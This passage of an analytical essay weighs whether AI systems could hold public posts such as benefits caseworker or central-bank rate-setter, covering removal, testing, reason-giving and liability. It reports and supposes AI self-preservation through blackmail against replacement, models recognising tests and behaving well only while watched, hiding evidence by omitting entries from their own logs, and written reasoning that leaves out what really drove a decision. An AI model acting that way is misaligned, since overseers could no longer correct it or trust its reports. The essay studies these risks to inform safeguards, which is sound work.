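If the gain is 100, in any units, and the chance of being caught is 0.2, V has to exceed 500. A governor with many years left to serve could easily value the post that highly, but V shrinks as the term runs out. If each remaining year is worth 100, the expected loss from removal is 200 with ten years left, twice the gain from misuse. With four years left it is only 80, which is less than the gain. Other penalties, such as fines and prison, can then raise the expected loss above the gain.

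The condition also assumes that honest officials are safe from removal. Suppose that 20% of officials who misuse their posts lose them, but so do 10% of those who don't. Misuse then adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, and V has to exceed 1,000 to deter it. This is a reason to protect governors that doesn't depend on the history of banking. When a president can fire officials for any reason, the threat of removal mainly discourages them from displeasing the president. Requiring the president to show a real cause gives honest officials less to fear, so the threat does more to discourage misconduct.

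If an AI system holds the post and keeping it is worth nothing to the system, V is zero, and so is p × V. The threat of removal then won't deter the system, even if detection is certain.

That matters because an AI system could still gain from misuse, even though it has no debts and no relatives seeking government contracts. The gain, b, need not be money. Training might leave a model with a slightly wrong goal, such as closing claims quickly whether or not the decisions are right. Each hasty rejection would then count as a gain by the model's own standard, and the prospect of being replaced would give it no reason to slow down. That prospect also wouldn't make the model more careful. A governor who fears a parliamentary committee may check a forecast twice, and this extra care is part of what the public gets from the threat of removal.

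V may not be zero for every system. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, placed models in a simulated firm where an executive planned to replace them, and gave the models access to emails showing that the executive was having an affair. Many of the models tried blackmail, and in one version Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and these models are now old. Still, the results show that a system can act as though staying in place mattered to it. A system might also try to stay in place to achieve another goal, since a model that aims to keep inflation at 2% can do so only while it sets the interest rate.

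Building AI systems that care about keeping their posts, so that the threat of removal would deter them, looks like a bad idea. Suppose V, the value a system places on its post, is 600. With p at 0.2, the threat is worth 120, which outweighs a gain of 100. But the system now has a reason to lower p. If it can get p down to 0.15, perhaps by leaving something out of its own logs, the threat is worth only 90, less than the gain. Human officials hide evidence too, but few of them write all the records that investigators will use. Safety researchers generally want the opposite kind of system, one that doesn't resist being shut down. The better they succeed, the closer V gets to zero and the less the threat of removal can deter.

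The threat of removal can still influence the company that supplies the model. If careful testing would cost the company 100, and there is a 0.2 chance that the agency would trace a fault to careless testing and cancel the contract, the threat makes testing worthwhile only if the contract is worth more than 500. A small supplier that depends on government work would be careful on those terms, but a developer with a billion customers might not notice the loss. Both can only be careful in advance, because the company is not there when the model decides a claim.

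### Choosing a faithful system

Selection doesn't require the system to care about anything. A system is faithful if it would stick to its mandate even when nobody could catch it doing otherwise. An agency that could identify faithful systems wouldn't need to threaten them.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate systems are faithful, and the agency has a test that 95% of faithful systems and 20% of unfaithful ones pass. Then 855 faithful systems and 20 unfaithful ones pass, so passing raises the agency's confidence that a system is faithful from 90% to 97.7% (855 out of 875). Passing a second, equally accurate test would raise it to 99.5%, provided the two tests' errors were independent.

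Of the 125 systems that fail the test, only 45 (36%) are faithful. An agency that replaces a system that failed with one that passed therefore raises the chance that its system is faithful from 36% to 97.7%, so removal works here even without deterrence.

This depends on unfaithful systems behaving in the test as they would in office. Suppose they can all recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 95% of them pass, the same rate as faithful systems. Then 855 faithful and 95 unfaithful systems pass. Of the 950 that pass, 90% are faithful, so the agency is as confident as it was before the test. Repeating the test will not help, because the same systems will recognise it again. If only half of the unfaithful systems can recognise it, a pass raises confidence to 93.7%.

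Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. Nominees also put on an act for their confirmation hearings, but a central banker has a long career that is hard to fake, while a new model has little record apart from its tests.

### How far anyone can trust the tests

Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling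 out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

METR was looking at catastrophes, not disability claims, and a model can be good enough for claims without meeting that standard. But METR's reasoning applies poorly to a public office. Someone who trusts a model because it can't do much has no grounds for trusting it once a government gives it power. A model that reads medical reports for a benefits agency can affect 100,000 people a year without breaking into anything, because the agency has already given it the means to do so.

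In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. That may be reassuring in this case, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed would probably pass an agency's test for the same reason. Apollo saw such reasoning only occasionally, so the finding doesn't show that unfaithful systems pass as often as faithful ones. But it makes a pass rate of 20% look optimistic for a system that can reason this way.

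An agency could mix invented claims into its daily caseload, which would be a better test than one the model can recognize, because the model could not predict which decisions an auditor would read. This would work well at a benefits agency, where claims look much alike and a few hundred extra would not stand out. It would work much less well at a central bank, because the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, for example, has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and a capable model could detect fake inflation figures by checking them against the news.

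### Switching off a system that people depend on

For removal to work, the agency must also be able to manage without the model. Suppose that 500 caseworkers used to decide the agency's 100,000 claims a year, and that the agency let them go after it installed the model. An auditor now finds that the model wrongly rejects 500 people a year. Switching it off would stop this, but the agency would need perhaps six months to hire and train new caseworkers, and 50,000 claims would pile up in that time. A minister who cares about claimants might well leave the model running. The company that supplies the model can work this out too, so threatening to cancel its contract would influence it much less.

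Users can also make removal difficult. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched a newer model. So many users who were fond of GPT-4o objected that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. A ministry would have stronger reasons to object, because it would rely on the model to do government work and would have years of its own software built around that model's quirks.

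For a benefits agency, the backup systems that Sætra wanted would consist largely of people who still know how to decide claims. The agency could reduce its dependence on the model by keeping 50 caseworkers to decide a tenth of the claims by hand, though this would be fairly expensive. If the model were removed, they could not replace it immediately, but they could take the most urgent cases and train new colleagues. While the model was in use, the agency could also compare their decisions with the model's.

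The value of removal also depends on the replacement. When a government fires a human official, the successor is a different person, with a different upbringing and different friends. A model's successor often comes from the same company, which trained it on much the same data with much the same methods. Suppose the old model failed the test, so that the chance it was faithful is 36%. If the new model has a 50% chance of inheriting its predecessor's character, and is otherwise a fresh draw from a pool that is 90% faithful, it has a 63% chance of being faithful. That is better than the old model's 36%, but well below the 90% for an entirely new candidate.

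Faults can also pass from one model to another in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, although the lists did not mention owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, and largely disappeared when they did not. So if an agency trains a replacement on its old model's decisions, the replacement may have the same faults. Buying from a different developer offers some protection, but perhaps not much, because developers train on a lot of the same text.

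### Independence from whoever holds the switch

If an agency solved all of these problems, it could easily remove its AI system at any moment and replace it with something better. That would be close to ideal for a benefits agency but a serious defect in a central bank. In her dissent, Sotomayor quoted the argument, from the 1935 case that *Slaughter* overturned, that nobody who holds office at another's pleasure can be relied on to stay independent of that person's will. Likewise, if the government can switch off an AI system at will, the system would not obviously prevent a rate cut timed for an election.

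The usual worry about at-will removal is intimidation. The Supreme Court feared that a governor under threat of removal would vote differently. The threat cannot intimidate an AI system that places no value on its post, though for the same reason it cannot deter the system either. The system will recommend the same unpopular rate rise whether or not the finance minister is threatening to replace it, whereas some human governors might give in.

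But a minister doesn't need to pressure a system that is easy to replace. Erdoğan dismissed Turkey's central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank had raised its main interest rate from 17% to 19%. His successor had publicly criticised high rates, and the bank began cutting them that September. Official inflation passed 80% the following year, although rising energy prices also contributed. Ağbal's courage made no difference, because the president could pick somebody else.

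AI would make this sort of picking much more reliable. A president who appoints a governor hoping for low rates may be disappointed, because people change their minds once in office. With AI, a minister could give ten models next month's data, see what rate each would set, and install the one that chose the lowest. This would look like careful selection, because the minister would have tested every candidate.

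Parliament could give the system the kind of protection Cook has, so that the minister could replace it only after an independent body had found, on published evidence, that it was departing from its mandate. But METR's review suggests that evidence of a hidden fault may be very hard to get, so a faulty system could keep its post because nobody could prove the fault. The courts run a similar risk with human governors, but a governor has only one vote on a committee, while an AI officeholder might decide alone. A short fixed term would limit the damage. So would a rule that the system loses its post unless it keeps passing new tests, although that again relies on the tests to detect the fault.

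It would probably be better to separate the power to stop the system from the power to choose its successor. A few named officials could suspend it immediately, for any reason they were willing to publish. A standing human committee that the minister had not picked would then set interest rates, and a new system would need the approval of, say, two-thirds of the legislature. The Congressional Research Service mentions supermajority votes as one tool Congress can still use to limit a president's control over agencies whose members the president can fire. A minister who wanted lower rates would therefore gain little by suspending the system.

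Handing decisions to a human committee when the system is suspended would still leave some room for abuse, since a minister who expected the committee to be softer on inflation could suspend the system just before a rate rise. It would also be costly, because the country would have to maintain a full committee of experts with the current knowledge and practice to set interest rates themselves. The country might then reasonably ask how much it gains by having the machine set rates rather than advise the committee.

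## Checking whether reasons can be demanded and verified

To show that an AI system was departing from its mandate, an independent body would need to know why the system decided as it did. Claimants need reasons too, because someone who doesn't know why a benefits agency refused her can't tell a tribunal what the agency got wrong. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that such complaints warn the agency of faults it should correct. The agency gets no such warning if people can't understand its decisions well enough to contest them.

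### How judges review experts

Judges have long reviewed decisions by people who know more than they do. A court that hears a challenge to a car safety rule can't redo the crash tests, so American administrative law concentrates on how an agency reaches and explains its decision. The agency has to keep a record of the evidence it considered and give its reasons when it decides. Before making most rules, it must also publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule against a seller of smoked whitefish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not answered the objection that the required heating would ruin the fish.

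The court then takes what lawyers call a "hard look" at the agency's reasoning, checking whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and the obvious alternatives, and whether its reasons support the choice. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, which had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags, an omission the judges could notice without any knowledge of crash engineering.

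An agency also can't defend a decision in court with a reason it didn't give when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they had bought while the company was reorganising, relying on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order, and refused to uphold it on any ground the commission hadn't given. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result from its own experience of such companies, and won in 1947. The managers gained nothing, but the commission had committed itself to a reason that courts could hold it to in later cases.

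### Caputo's proposal to apply these rules to AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes applying these rules to AI systems that help govern AI. Agencies know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their purpose. Caputo thinks AI systems pose the same two problems and that similar rules could help. People would give a system a limited task with a clear guiding principle and keep some decisions for themselves. The system would have to give reasons, follow a set procedure, and consider public comments. For example, it might propose the point at which a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal.

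Much of this would transfer easily to AI. Software can log every document a model was given, and a model could answer 50,000 public comments individually, which few agencies could manage. But the agency has to own the log. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) points out that administrative law assumes a public body holds the record and the reasons, while a government that buys AI from suppliers leaves much of that material with them. Secrecy can also make a system unlawful. The District Court of The Hague ruled that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because it was not transparent and foreseeable enough.

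The rule against inventing reasons afterwards is harder to apply to AI, because someone has to be able to tell a true reason from an invented one. Investigators can check a human official's stated reasons by reading drafts and emails and interviewing people who were involved. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, supposedly to help enforce voting rights. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question long before, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court concluded in 2019 that the official reason was contrived. If a model reads a file and writes a refusal letter, the only evidence of its reasons may be text that the same model produced.

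### Danaher's argument from opacity

A court reviewing an agency's decision assumes that somebody could understand it. Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algorithms may make this impossible. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. His argument is about what he calls opacity, the worry that nobody can follow an algorithm's reasoning. He treats governments' covert collection and use of data as a separate worry about privacy.

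Danaher first asks what gives a government the right to coerce people. Some philosophers say it depends on the outcomes of the government's decisions, and others say it depends on its procedures. Danaher thinks both count. Someone who cared only about outcomes could justify mistreating a witness to get more accurate evidence, and someone who ignored them could defend a respectful process that reliably led to bad decisions.

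He then borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who examined the case for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to reach good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government must be able to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand. Danaher applies the same requirement to algorithms:

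1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate procedures.

To support the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that a series of sensible steps could make public decisions similarly dependent on algorithms people don't understand. Making the algorithms easier to understand would be difficult because companies and governments keep them secret, many learn their rules from data, and they run on top of other complicated software.

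Danaher thinks people need to know more than roughly what a system is for. A taxpayer, for example, should be able to examine the factors that make a system pick someone for an audit, though not every detail of the calculation. He doesn't want governments to scrap these systems, because they can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and may be less biased than officials. He treats the loss of understanding as one drawback to weigh against such benefits.

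Danaher was writing about data-mining systems, which mostly produced a score. Language models can give reasons in plain English, and a claimant could ask one to explain a refusal at any hour. In that respect, people may now understand decisions better than they did when a clerk sent a form letter. But an explanation helps only if it is true, and a model can write a convincing one for almost any decision.

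### Replies to Danaher

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) suggests that people may overestimate the problem. Many systems use fairly simple models that people can follow, such as decision trees, and researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complicated ones. This is a good answer for the fixed-rule programs that German authorities mostly use, but a weaker one for large language models.

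Another reply is that human officials are opaque too. The psychologists Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed research on sentencing and concluded that judges' stated reasons were not a reliable guide to what had influenced them. In studies of bail decisions, judges listed many considerations, such as a defendant's ties to the community, but mostly did what the prosecutor recommended. People also accept expertise that can't be put into words. An experienced judge may assess witnesses well without being able to explain how. If that is acceptable, it seems inconsistent to reject an equally accurate machine because it can't explain its decisions either. Most voters never study how officials reach decisions, so on this view they would lose little from a machine's opacity, and governments should choose whatever gets the best outcomes.

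This reply is right that AI should face no higher standard than real officials do. But even a judge's insincere reason has some use. Suppose a judge refuses bail, saying the defendant "has no local ties", when he has four children at the local school. A higher court can overturn the decision without ever learning what really moved the judge. An appeal court could do the same if an AI system gave a false reason. But a bias or a wrong standard could still lie behind thousands of decisions whose stated reasons all look respectable, and detecting it would require finding what really caused those decisions.

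Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of duties to the public and violations of the public's rights. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Danaher's objection is weaker when applied to them. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

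A claimant has a right to reasons from the state as well as from the caseworker. The state owes the claimant reasons whether it decides through a clerk, a committee or a model. If it installs a system that can't supply true ones, the state is in breach, even if the model has no duties and so can't wrong the claimant as a caseworker who hides her reasons does.

Under Bovens's definition, an accountable actor has an obligation to explain its conduct. If Volkov is right that algorithms have no such obligations, an AI officeholder could give explanations without being obliged to, and a forum that received a false one would have nobody to accuse of lying. Better explanations could solve Danaher's problem, but this deeper one would remain until some person or institution took on the duty to explain.

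### Letting people see that the state treats them fairly

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people need the state to treat them as equals and need to be able to see that it does, a requirement philosophers call publicity. Otherwise they have to take the word of officials who make mistakes and have biases. For a benefits agency, publicity means that a decision must rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the individual case, and that the claimant can find out those reasons. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that people must be able to know about and challenge any governing power, which opaque computer systems may make impossible.

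Publishing a system's code would not satisfy this requirement if a claimant needed a computer science degree to read it. Statistical systems have a further difficulty, because they often sort people by their resemblance to others. If most people with a similar medical history found work, that is a fact about those people, whereas the test under the act is whether this claimant can work. Officials who rely on stereotypes make the same mistake, but a machine can make it with any combination of facts in the file, including ones that nobody would recognise as a stereotype.

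Parliament could meet part of the demand by debating openly whether to use such a system, and by making sure that people, not another model, decide appeals. A tribunal that hears a case afresh can read the medical report and give its own reasons, so it doesn't need to know why the model refused the claim. But this helps only claimants who appeal, and a claimant who gets a plausible refusal letter may see no point in appealing.

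### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers can measure how often a model leaves out what influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The questions contained hints toward a particular answer. Another model checked the cases where a hint had influenced the answer and found that the written working acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

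So in about three cases in ten, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that didn't mention something that had influenced the answer. The exact rates depend on the scoring method. A different method put one model at 71.9% instead of 81.0%, and DeepSeek's model at 97.6%. Planted hints are also artificial, though a benefits file may well contain something similar, such as an earlier assessor's recommendation.

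*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The model's step-by-step reasoning was 96% as similar between opposite answers as between matching ones. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A tribunal reviewing a model's decision to deny a claim would learn little from such reasoning about why the claim failed, since the model could have written almost the same text and granted it.

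Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Caputo hoped that reading models' reasoning and examining their internals might give the public a fuller guarantee than it gets from human agencies, but the written reasoning, at least, seems to be getting less informative as models improve.

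### What researchers can learn from inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that turns those numbers into readable text. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. The researchers train the two together, so the description has to carry enough information for the reconstruction to work. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a truthful description, but the descriptions became more informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention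 this. An agency would want to know about such cases when choosing a model.

A tribunal needs to know what caused a decision, and interpretability tools have done badly at showing this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a record of something a model had done and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have altered the model's behaviour. Sometimes the agent could also use one of three interpretability tools, including the one that produces text. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the researchers proposed to change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The text-producing tool stated an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. In a benefits case, such output might show that the model had registered the claimant's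 age, but not whether her age contributed to the refusal.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team. Lindsey's team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor could use them to choose which cases to investigate, but a court shouldn't yet accept their output as proof of why a model refused somebody.

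### Rerunning a refused claim with one fact changed

Karvonen and colleagues also used a simpler method, which needs no access to a model's internals. They changed one thing in a prompt, ran the model again many times, and compared the results. Google's Gemma model, for example, had misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

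A tribunal could do the same with a benefit claim. Suppose a former warehouse worker with a back injury applies for the disability allowance. The model refuses, and its letter gives the reason that she can sit for an hour at a time and could therefore do a desk job. Her file also mentions that she looks after her grandchildren two afternoons a week. The tribunal has the agency run the original file and three altered versions 30 times each:

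| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 27 |
| She can sit for only ten minutes | 4 |
| No mention of the grandchildren | 11 |
| A different surname | 27 |

The tribunal now knows that the letter gave a real reason but left out another. If the file hadn't mentioned the grandchildren, the model would probably have granted the claim. No court could establish this about a human caseworker, who can't forget the file and decide the claim again. American courts rarely even let lawyers question officials about their reasoning. The tribunal can then ask whether the act allows the agency to count childcare against a claimant, a question of law that rerunning the model can't answer.

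This result, however, applies only to one file and one version of the model. If the supplier has updated the model since the refusal, the tribunal is testing the successor, so the agency has to keep the old version and its exact instructions. Changing one fact can also suggest others. Someone who can sit for only ten minutes is probably in a lot of pain, and the model may have responded to that. A small difference, such as a fall from 27 refusals to 24, may also be chance, and the agency would need about 200 runs of each version of the file to detect a difference of that size reliably. For the same reason, getting the same result after changing the surname doesn't rule out a small bias.

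One cause can also hide another. Suppose a different claimant's file mentions both childcare and an evening course, and the model treats either as enough to show that the claimant can work. Removing either one alone would not change the decision, so an investigator who tested one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns against relying on explanations that tell claimants which change would have won their case. These explanations help people get what they want, but they don't reveal the full reasons for a decision or show that those reasons were good. They also give the state more power over people's lives. If the agency told the warehouse worker that she would have qualified without the childcare, she might stop looking after her grandchildren to get the allowance, although parliament never decided that grandparents should have to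 choose between the two. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead, by standards that the public has settled through politics.

The agency could also rerun the 5,000 borderline claims that the model refuses each year with every mention of childcare removed, and count how many decisions change. If 400 changed, the model would in effect be applying a rule against carers, and the minister would have to defend the rule or forbid it. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at roughly $1 to $2, so even 5,000 separate investigations would cost only about $5,000 to $10,000.

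A parliamentary committee could question a rate-setting system in the same way. A central bank governor can only guess what the bank would have done if unemployment had been two points higher. With an AI system, the committee could change the unemployment figure and run the decision again, although the system might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. If its mandate covered jobs as well as prices, but it chose the same interest rate however high the committee set unemployment, the committee would have good evidence that it was ignoring half its mandate, even if every explanation it had published mentioned jobs.

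## Finding who pays when a decision does harm

By the time a tribunal finds that a model wrongly refused a claim, the claimant may have gone without the money for months. Liability law determines who pays for such losses. People expect it to compensate victims, deter carelessness and punish serious wrongdoing. When a reckless driver pays for the damage himself, that one payment serves all three purposes. Officials hardly ever pay personally, so anyone asking whether an AI system could be liable has to consider compensation, deterrence and punishment separately.

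### How little of the cost falls on officials

In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl went into hospital believing she would have her appendix removed. She learned the truth after she married and could not become pregnant, and she sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that Stump was immune, because American judges do not have to pay damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The usual justification is that almost every case has a loser, and a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever side was more likely to sue.

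Most other American officials have qualified immunity, so they pay damages only if they violated a right that earlier court decisions had clearly established. Two men accused police officers in Fresno, California, of seizing about $275,000 in cash and rare coins during a search, reporting $50,000 and keeping the rest. A federal appeals court ruled for the officers in 2019 because no earlier ruling had clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violates the Constitution.

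Central bankers have similar protection. Britain's Banking Act 2009 shields the Bank of England and its staff from damages claims over their work as the monetary authority, unless they acted in bad faith or breached somebody's human rights. A borrower who loses a house because of a mistaken rate rise therefore cannot claim damages from the governor.

English law lets people sue a dishonest official for misfeasance in public office. The claimant must show that the official either meant to injure them or acted unlawfully, knowing or not caring that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm. This is very hard to prove. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, thousands of depositors accused Bank of England officials of misfeasance in supervising it. The case lasted more than a decade and went to the House of Lords twice before BCCI's liquidators dropped it mid-trial in 2005.

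Even when a court orders officials to pay damages, someone else usually pays them. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz collected records from 44 of the largest American police agencies and 37 smaller ones to find out who pays when people sue officers for violating their civil rights. In the large agencies, according to The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases*, victims received $735 million in 9,225 cases between 2006 and 2011. Officers contributed $171,300 of that, and governments paid the other 99.98%. Officers contributed something in 0.41% of cases, and no officer in the study paid punitive damages, the extra sum a jury adds to punish.

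Most of the officers who did pay worked in New York. Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014) reports that officers there contributed in 34 cases, with a median payment of $2,125. These figures are old and cover police officers rather than technocrats, but they show that victims can receive a lot of money without the person who harmed them paying any of it.

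Such payments can still encourage care if they come out of the budget of someone who can prevent the harm. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, points out that a police chief is more likely to do something about a reckless officer if the chief's own budget shrinks as a result. Insurers can have the same effect. In 2010 the small city of Maywood, California, lost its insurance, partly because of claims against its police, and had to disband the force.

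### When the state pays

The simplest arrangement is for the government to pay for harm done by an AI decision-maker, as American cities already do for their police. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to work out whether people on benefits had been overpaid. It spread their annual income evenly across the year, so it often produced debts that people with irregular work did not owe. The government settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A government can afford such sums, and victims don't have to work out which company wrote which part of the software.

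Governments largely decide for themselves when people can sue them. The United States accepts liability for many of its employees' careless acts, though not for decisions that involve policy judgment. English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful decision. A claimant who wins her appeal gets the allowance she should have had, but perhaps nothing for the flat she lost while she waited. A parliament that handed such decisions to a machine could promise to compensate anyone harmed by a wrong decision, even if nobody had been careless. Victims of the machine would then be better compensated than many victims of human officials, such as the woman whose sterilisation Judge Stump approved, who could get nothing from him.

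However, paying compensation from general taxation does little to deter careless work. The company that supplied the model loses nothing, and the minister who bought it may have left the post before the compensation is due.

### When the maker pays

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless they are substantially modified after that date. A big enough update could therefore bring a model that an agency already uses under the directive.

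Several of the rules suit AI well. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is hard with a system that nobody fully understands. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and a defect seems likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects that an update introduces. It can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

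The directive is hard to apply to public decisions because it covers only some kinds of harm. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If a public hospital's AI system misread a scan and a patient died, the family could have a claim against the manufacturer. The warehouse worker who wrongly lost her disability allowance could not claim for the allowance. If the refusal made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim for that, but she would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is awkward to argue about a program that reads medical reports. Somebody whose mortgage payments went up because an AI system raised interest rates would have no claim.

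National law may still let people sue over financial loss if they can prove somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

The directive also makes open-weight models less attractive than they seemed when considering only who controls the updates. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so if an agency downloaded such a model and it did harm, there might be no manufacturer to hold liable. An agency that retrained the model heavily might itself count as the manufacturer.

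### When a bond or an insurer pays

An agency doesn't have to wait for liability law to make the supplier pay. It can require a bond, a sum of money that somebody sets aside in advance to cover harm. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That is 5,000 wrong decisions, and if each costs the victim 2,000 on average, the total loss is:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 2,000 = 10,000,000 a year

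This comes to only 10 per decision, which an agency could easily add to the cost of running the system.

The bond may have to be much bigger than 10 million, though, because a model's errors often have a common cause. If they were independent, as the errors of hundreds of caseworkers largely are, the total would hardly change from year to year, and 11 million would nearly always be enough. But if a bad update raised the error rate to 5% for one month before anyone noticed, the year's losses would be 17.5 million. If nobody noticed for a whole year, they would be 100 million. So the right size for the bond depends mostly on how quickly the agency would detect a fault.

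An insurer could cover the bad years in return for a regular premium. But insurers rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, and 20 agencies using the same model might all have the same accident. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American company, was among the insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

If the fund is large enough, victims receive the same 10 million whoever put the money in. The effect on everybody else is very different. Suppose that 3 million a year of extra testing by the supplier would halve the errors, and so save 5 million in payments:

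| Who funds the bond | Victims receive, without the testing | Who keeps the 5 million if errors halve |
|---|---|---|
| National treasury | 10 million | Taxpayers |
| The agency, from its own budget | 10 million | The agency |
| The supplier | 10 million | The supplier |
| An insurer, for a fixed premium | 10 million | The insurer |
| The AI system, from an account in its name | 10 million | Nobody, unless someone can withdraw what is left |

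The supplier has a financial reason to do the testing only when it funds the bond itself, because it then spends 3 million to save 5 million. It will probably charge the government more to cover the expected payments, so taxpayers may bear most of the cost. But once the price is fixed, the supplier keeps whatever it saves by preventing errors. If the agency funds the bond, it can still demand the testing if it knows enough to ask. An insurer can encourage testing by offering a lower premium to suppliers who do it.

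Even a bond funded by the supplier won't deter carelessness if most victims never claim. If only one victim in four claims, the fund pays out 2.5 million, and halving the errors saves the supplier just 1.25 million, which is less than the cost of testing. The agency could instead check 10,000 decisions at random, find about 50 errors, and charge the supplier for 100 times as many, which again comes to 10 million. This would restore the supplier's reason to take care, but most victims would still be without their money until somebody identified them.

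The agency also has to decide which mistakes the supplier must pay for. Only people whose claims the model wrongly refuses will complain. But if the supplier pays only for wrongful refusals, it can cut its bill by making the model approve nearly everybody. Judges have immunity because of much the same worry, that liability would skew their decisions. Random checks would reduce the problem, because auditors could count wrongful approvals too.

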